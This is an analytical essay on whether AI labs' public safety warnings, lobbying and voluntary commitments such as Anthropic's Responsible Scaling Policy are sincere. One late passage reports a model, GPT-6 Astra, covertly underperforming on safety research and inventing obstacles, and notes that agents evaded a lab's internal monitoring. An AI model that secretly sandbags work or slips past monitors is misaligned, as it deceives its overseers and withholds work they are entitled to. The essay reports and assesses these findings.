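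The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the May experiment, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in June also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of which headlines they had read.

These results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, which extinction warnings use up. They are weaker evidence about legislators, whose time is limited. A government that devotes a summit to catastrophic risk, as Britain did in November 2023, may do less about biased hiring software even if its voters care about both. Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to news headlines, so their experiments cannot show whether people trust a company more or less when its own chief executive gives the warning.

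### What the labs lobbied for

In June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a paper it sent to officials in 2022, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. The label would have brought legal duties on transparency and human oversight. The version the European Parliament approved that June did not automatically apply the label to general-purpose systems.

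OpenAI had a reasonable argument, since the same model can write a poem or sort job applicants, and only the second use is obviously risky. The licence Altman proposed was also meant for more powerful systems than GPT-3. But the European rule was close to becoming law and would have applied to OpenAI immediately, whereas Altman had only proposed the American agency in testimony. OpenAI's preferred wording would have moved much of the burden to customers who used its model for risky purposes.

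Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology. That is hard to reconcile with the licence he had proposed two years earlier. By 2025 OpenAI had strong competitors in the United States and China, so a delay would have hurt it more than in 2023, when it was comfortably ahead. The new administration in Washington was also hostile to AI regulation. Altman may sincerely have changed his mind about the risk of falling behind China, but his reversal is what one would expect if he were serving OpenAI's interests.

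Anthropic's record is more mixed. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and follow them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic at first offered to support it only if legislators dropped a proposed new regulator and stopped the state from penalising a company before a catastrophe had occurred. After legislators amended the bill to meet some of these requests, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

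Some supporters of the bill thought Anthropic had weakened it. Yet the amended bill would have applied equally to Anthropic and its larger competitors, and Anthropic was the only one of the four to say anything in the bill's favour. Complying would have been a modest burden for Anthropic, because it already had a written safety policy of the kind the bill required.

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California bill that became law that month and requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Again, Anthropic already did most of what the law requires, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a large rival that had published little.

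### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

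Amodei (2025) replied a week later, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was running at $7 billion a year. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

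The exemption is a good answer to Sacks's accusation, because a start-up can build a product on someone else's model, or train its own, and earn a great deal before the law's main duties apply to it. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect start-ups that pay for Claude but not those that train competing models. A stronger charge would have been that Anthropic favours rules requiring other large companies to do what it already does.

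Anthropic had also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban from a spending bill by 99 votes to 1. Amodei objected that the ban offered no federal standard to replace the state laws. The ban would have spared Anthropic and its rivals the same regulation, and opposing it annoyed the White House while the company was selling to the federal government. Keeping quiet would have been easier if Anthropic had wanted only to make money.

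The statement also promoted Anthropic. Amodei called the company the fastest-growing software company in history and listed its government contracts, including one with the military worth up to $200 million. He also said that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. That refusal costs Anthropic money, but the limits on chip sales to China that he requested in the same statement would mostly burden chipmakers and Chinese labs.

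### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

By 2026 some executives had gone from asking for safety rules to asking for slower AI development. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Clark, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's software. Favaro and Clark warned that AI might become able to design its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that people could then lose control of it. They thought the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development.

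*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic's post as urging an industry-wide pause, but the post made a narrower commitment. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. Methods for verifying this did not exist yet, and Anthropic promised to help research them. It admitted that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. It also said that one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which lab was ahead.

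Which labs would lose from a joint pause depends on its design. If every lab stopped where it was, the leader would keep its lead. If regulators set a ceiling on capability, the leader would have to wait while the others caught up. Nolan noted that Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI to become the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion, and had confidentially filed paperwork for a share offering the week before. The post did not specify which of the two designs a pause should follow.

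A critic quoted by Willison suggested that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could. He did not want a slowdown himself, but was arguing that Anthropic had chosen the reverse by using its best model to build the next one. His rule would clearly slow the leader, but it might speed up everyone else, which is a serious drawback if the others are less careful.

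On 28 July employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down deliberately. A copy of the signatures that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 people, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The next day Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

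In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. If labs are in this position, a sincere executive can race while asking for a binding limit. This partly answers Newport's argument that labs would stop work at once if they believed their own warnings. But an insincere executive can make the same request without giving anything up, knowing that governments may take years to agree.

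The employees' signatures are somewhat better evidence than their leaders'. Many staff own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and 267 signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some saw a personal risk in signing. Nearly half came from Anthropic, which could mean that its staff worry more, or that signing was easier there because the chief executive had signed too. The breadth of the list makes it harder to dismiss the statement as one company's marketing.

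In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators working inside each lab, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China without relaxing limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

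Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, observed that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with the essay within hours. He thought the word "frontier" worked "like a moat", protecting companies already there. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf also doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself. The rivals may have agreed quickly because they were all at the frontier and stood to benefit from this protection. A simpler explanation is that agreeing with an essay didn't commit them to anything.

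In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. A speed limit would most restrict the lab that relies most on AI to build AI. Anthropic says it relies on AI heavily for this, so the proposal could restrict it more than most of its rivals. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training, which is more expensive than publishing an essay.

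### The open-weight letter

A few days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Google and OpenAI signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline.

Amodei explained the refusal in a blog post. He said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he described the less capable ones as "a public good". He was concerned about powerful models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. Willison noted that Amodei also asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

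Restricting open-weight models would help Anthropic, which sells access to Claude at premium prices and loses business to cheaper downloadable models, many of them Chinese. A crackdown on distillation would help it more directly, by making Claude harder to imitate. But Google and OpenAI also depend on selling access to closed models, and they signed. Both had also released open-weight models, so they had interests on both sides. Nvidia's interest was clearer, because everyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips.

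Refusing to sign hurt Anthropic, which Axios described as increasingly isolated from developers, policymakers and partners just as it was preparing to sell shares. A company concerned only with its image could have signed the popular letter and lobbied quietly for restrictions afterwards. Anthropic's position was commercially convenient but unpopular, and it matched what the company had long said about dangerous models, so the episode is consistent with both sincerity and self-interest.

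### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

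Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's version much weaker. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves and be paid by the labs. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

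Under the draft, the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override several state laws on frontier AI, and the Commerce Department could not tighten the standards later without another act of Congress.

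Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on security at AI companies and on the risks of automated AI research. He also saw why Anthropic might want to limit the government's power. The Pentagon had blacklisted it in February, and export controls had forced its best models offline for almost three weeks that summer. A court hearing is a sensible protection against officials who want to punish a particular company.

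But Anthropic had wanted similar limits before it had any quarrel with the Trump administration. In 2024 it asked California to drop penalties that applied before a catastrophe had occurred. This suggests that it has long preferred rules that leave release decisions mainly to the developer. The draft's limits would protect every lab, though they would most help the lab whose models had just been taken offline.

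Anthropic first defended the draft bill. A spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said they reflected a framework Anthropic had promoted openly since June. After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reproduces comments in which Cimino said that the draft left out some of Anthropic's aims, and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law.

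That explanation is plausible for an essay a few weeks old. Mowshowitz objected that legislators learn from a draft what a company would settle for, and that Anthropic had offered this one as late as September. The public essays contained the proposals likely to burden Anthropic most, while the private draft contained protections for developers. If leaders who mean their warnings should say the same thing in private as in public, the draft is evidence against Anthropic, even though the November essay added speed limits to its public proposals for legislation.

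In December Amodei gave another account, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, his team had gone beyond its intended task, and he had not read the result. This makes it less likely that he deliberately deceived anyone, but it also means he had not checked whether the legislative text his company was showing to Congress matched what he was telling the public.

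## Voluntary safety promises and whether companies keep them

A company can make a safety promise about its own conduct whenever it likes, whereas it has to persuade legislators to pass a law. The promise helps to market the company as soon as it is published, because recruits, customers and officials can give the company credit before the promise has been tested. It also gives outsiders a standard that they can later show the company has failed to meet, which general talk about a careful culture does not.

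Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best-documented example. In 2023, the British government urged labs to publish safety policies. Anthropic responded with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which said that "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP was a commitment to pause if the company's safety procedures fell behind its models.

A voluntary safety promise is good evidence of sincerity only if a company would lose a lot by breaking it. Suppose a promise to pause is worth 10 to a company in trust, there is an even chance that the company will one day have to honour it, and a pause would mean a loss of 50. A company that intends to keep the promise expects to lose 15, which is (0.5 × 50) − 10. If breaking the promise would mean a loss of only 5 in reputation, a company that intends to break it expects to gain 7.5, so the promise is more attractive to the insincere company.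 The insincere company does better by staying silent only if it would lose more than 20 by breaking the promise. A sincere company may still make the promise, but only if its leaders value preventing the harm that a pause would avert at more than 30.

### The original pause commitment

Anthropic (2023) published the first RSP in September 2023. It dealt only with catastrophes, which it defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely copying the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs:

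- ASL-1 was for models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 was for the models of the day, including Claude 2. They might offer some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful.
- ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.
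- Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined, but promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures mainly protected a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and Anthropic had to have them in place before it continued training. Deployment measures protected against misuse, and Anthropic needed them before anyone, including its own staff, could use the model.

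Anthropic promised to test a model every three months, and also whenever its "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, so a model could grow fourfold between tests without reaching that level.

Anthropic promised to pause training and study the risk if a test gave a warning and the next level's containment measures were not ready. It would not resume until the measures were in place, unless the warning was a false alarm. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

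Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, saying it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it said it would consult governments before loosening its rules.

But Anthropic could always rewrite the policy with its board's approval. The board first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors.

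### How Anthropic kept the early promises

The first misses were small. Anthropic's (2026) page of RSP updates still includes an October 2024 list of where the company fell short in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. Few companies would voluntarily disclose a three-day delay, but Anthropic dealt with it partly by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

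Anthropic's promise was tested in May 2025, when the company could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards, as it had said it would. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes how much work this took. Anthropic had to build filters that block dangerous requests, run them cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get partner companies to use them too. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the policy and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, believes the company would not have done so well without something like the RSP.

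That same month Anthropic also relaxed the security standard. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) no longer required the company to protect its weights against theft by employees with sophisticated access. Anthropic argued that the change made little difference to the risk because so few people could carry out such a theft. This may be correct, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the month it first had to meet it, which invites the suspicion that it could not have met the old one.

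### Did rivals race to the top?

Anthropic has always defended the RSP partly as a way to start its "race to the top". It hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would then turn the copies into law (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI released a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have now adopted such frameworks. It adds that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and rules under the EU's AI Act.

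It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused. The non-profit evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, was developing the general idea with Karnofsky's help before Anthropic adopted it. The British government was asking for such policies in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish them. A lab that wrote a framework that year may have been responding to governments as much as to Anthropic. Still, Anthropic's example showed officials that a lab could accept such a policy and keep growing.

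Competitors also copied the escape clauses. The second version of Anthropic's safety policy, in October 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its own framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every lab has such a clause, the least careful one can release all the others from their promises. The race to the top spread safety policies and some real safeguards, including filters against biological weapons at several companies, but it did not produce a lab that would stop while the others carried on.

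### What changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are now recommendations. The table compares the conditions for a pause.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
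|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | A model nears a level whose safeguards are not ready | A model in training matches or exceeds one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security is not ready | Either Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, or all competitors at that level can show this and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs |
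| When it may resume | The safeguards are in place | The security is in place and sufficient | It can make the case for safety or has lost its lead; or it has matched its competitors |
| How competitors can loosen the rule | Only in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones | There is no duty to delay unless Anthropic is clearly ahead or all relevant competitors are careful |

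A "highly capable" model is one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. These rules therefore don't require Anthropic to delay a less capable model, although it promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections.

In the table, the only situation with no duty to pause is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic's leaders say they fear this situation most. In 2023 they promised to pause in this situation too, unless the danger became an extreme emergency.

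The burden of proof has also moved. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that it is ahead or "strong evidence" that its competitors are careful. Labs keep their best models secret, so Anthropic will often lack this evidence, and uncertainty now allows it to go ahead instead of requiring caution.

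Anthropic took on some new duties in exchange. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grade itself against them. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't have to delay a model to do so.

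Anthropic has amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since. In April it clarified that it was free to pause even when the rules did not require it, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. A later version says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the rules do not cover. This shows the company's attitude but adds no obligation, because it had always been free to pause.

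### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is its usual one, that if it stopped alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as telling Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

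Anthropic had also expected its tests to give clearer results. It hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

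Some of the future safeguards may also have been unachievable. The research organisation RAND described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed hackers within about two years, except by pausing development or taking an equally drastic step. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds in that time.

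Karnofsky argues that the old promise distorted the measurements. The people running the tests had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a line if doing so would trigger a ruinous pause. Anthropic's updates provide some support for this. Two weeks before the revision, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

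A critic can use the same facts against Anthropic, because it removed the penalty just as its models were approaching the threshold. Karnofsky said he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and that he did not think the risk from current systems was high. Both accounts could be true, since the thresholds were badly designed and Anthropic also had a great deal to lose by keeping them.

### The critics' answer

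Most of the informed critics did not argue that Anthropic should have kept a bad policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought that the old RSP was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He complained that the company had benefited from a promise and should answer for breaking it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not follow the Sirens.

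Zvi Mowshowitz collected other examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In 2023 a critic complained that Anthropic did not make clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Another LessWrong staff member, Ruben Bloom, recalled employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capability. After it did, he said, they cited the RSP as the reason not to worry.

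After the revision, Hubinger answered that he had only described where the lines were and had not said they would never move. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy. He said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or of people who had made important plans because of such promises. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

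The texts mostly support the critics on this point. Anthropic printed the pause commitment in bold on the second page of its first policy and promoted it to the British government as the most notable part. Anthropic also reserved the right to amend the policy, but said it expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a new level. A reader in 2023 would reasonably have expected the details to change but the pause commitment to remain.

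Williams and Freund criticised the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest withdrawal to a promise that Anthropic would have escaped by arguing that its own models added little to the risk. But they regretted losing the warning that a pause would have given, because a report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract far less attention than a lab that stopped work. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing anything like the new Risk Reports.

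The old promise would have taken effect within the year. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required at least security against state-level thieves for a model able to double the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the current policy's very similar threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the old rules, it would have needed to have that security, use its escape clause or rewrite the policy during the share sale. The current policy allowed it to continue unless it was clearly ahead or all its competitors were careful.

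Breaking the promise does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much commercially. By June 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI to become the most valuable AI lab. It might have grown faster if it had kept the commitment, but investors did not treat the change as a disaster. Anthropic mainly lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely, some of whom will now discount its future promises. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever pauses for a long time at serious cost. The training delay that Amodei disclosed in November would count if it proves to have been long and expensive.

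### Promises at OpenAI and Google

In July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI announced a team that would work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised to give this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be provided over four years. That was less than it sounded, because the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If the company had secured 100 units by that date, it owed the team 20, which would be only 2% of the total if that later grew to 1,000. The 20% figure would still have impressed a researcher deciding where to work.

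Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had not published a schedule or any record of the team's computing use, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people left and spoke about it.

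OpenAI has also changed how it describes its purpose. In its tax filing for 2023, it gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, it wrote only that it would ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The newer wording closely follows a sentence in the charter OpenAI published in 2018, when few doubted its interest in safety, so the missing "safely" is weak evidence that the company cares less about safety, though some critics read it as an admission. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more significant, since OpenAI was then turning its commercial arm into a more conventional company.

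Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and published principles that flatly ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it may have given up less than the contract's value suggests.

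In February 2025 Google removed its list of things it would not do with AI. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said that there was now global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later. Both companies made a promise when it was fairly easy to keep, then cited competitors when they withdrew it after it became hard to keep. Google's promise had lasted nearly seven years, though, and probably affected which contracts the company pursued.

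### Comparing the companies

Individual cases could mislead, because journalists write about broken promises more often than kept ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. They turned the commitments into a detailed checklist and gave each company credit for the items it had publicly shown it was doing.

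OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. The method measures disclosure, so a company with strong security could score zero if it had good reasons not to describe its defences. It also favours companies that publish a lot about safety, including those that use safety most in their marketing. The study covered only the White House commitments, so OpenAI's score does not reflect its failure to supply its safety team with computing power.

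The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies in six areas, using evidence on 35 indicators that the institute gathered from public documents and a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.67 points, where a C is 2), followed by OpenAI with a C+ (2.31) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.08). xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each received a D or D−.

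Anthropic's lead supports its claim to be more careful than its competitors, but the difference between first and third place is less than one grade. No company received higher than a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe, the subject on which Anthropic's safety messaging differs most from that of its competitors. The experts graded the companies before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

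A higher score on a safety test may only reflect a more capable model. The 2024 study *Safetywashing* used standard ability tests to give each of dozens of models a single capability score, then checked how closely each safety test followed that score. For two well-known tests, one of truthfulness and one of moral judgement, the correlation was about 0.8, so capability statistically accounted for roughly 64% (0.8²) of the differences in how the models ranked. A lab could have trained a bigger model and advertised the rise in both scores as an improvement in safety.

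Scores on some other tests, including several for bias, had little connection with capability, and the more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge. The models and many of the tests are now out of date, but the method still works for any new safety score a company advertises.

### Outside checks and bad news

Public documents give only limited information, so labs have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements.

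Anthropic went further in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Unlike a bank, which must by law admit its examiners, a lab can end these arrangements.

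METR's findings made poor publicity for Anthropic. In October it reviewed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

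The review shows why access matters. A reader of Anthropic's own report would have learned that the risk was low and might have attributed that to the company's care. METR agreed that the risk was low but gave a much less flattering reason, which will stop applying as models improve.

Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), which reported that its own GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. The company then gave it matched programming tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

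The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems had mostly missed the behaviour.

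Publishing bad news is evidence of sincerity only if it would have hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one. OpenAI probably lost little business, because few customers use its models for safety research, and a story about a model with moral scruples also makes the model look impressive. The admission about its monitoring is harder to explain as promotion. But METR had already reported in October that an AI agent could evade OpenAI's internal monitoring in several ways, so the company had less reputation to protect on that subject. A lab that expects outsiders to find a problem also has a selfish reason to announce it first.

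Letting evaluators in before anyone knows what they will find is a better signal that a company has little to hide than choosing afterwards what to publish. A company with more to hide expects to lose more from giving access, so it has a stronger reason to refuse. The strength of the signal depends on what the company can still withhold. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

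## Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and how its rivals answered

On 4 February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep advertisements out of Claude. Users can check this promise themselves, whereas outsiders usually need a lab's cooperation to check a safety promise. Anthropic also released four short films that day mocking chatbots that sell things, and it paid to show two of them around the Super Bowl four days later. OpenAI, the obvious target, replied that the films were dishonest and that its own approach was fairer to people without much money.

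### From "Keep Thinking" to "A Time and a Place"

In May 2025 Anthropic put up billboards in San Francisco that read "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama". Goldman (2026) writes in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* that many people saw a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. That September Anthropic launched "Keep Thinking", a multi-million-dollar campaign by the agency Mother. Briefly's *Ad of the Day* quotes the campaign's central idea, that "there's never been a better time to have a problem".

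The campaign presented Claude as a partner for people with hard problems, and hardly mentioned danger. Griffin, in *AI might finally have its first good ad campaign*, welcomed the change. He complained that the industry's earlier marketing had amounted to telling people "you're all going to die", or at least that they would lose their jobs, and thought Anthropic had finally done the obvious thing and shown what its product was good for. But few people had heard of Claude. *A Time And A Place* (Clio Awards, 2026), Mother's prize entry for the next campaign, put awareness at 17%, against 95% for the market leader.

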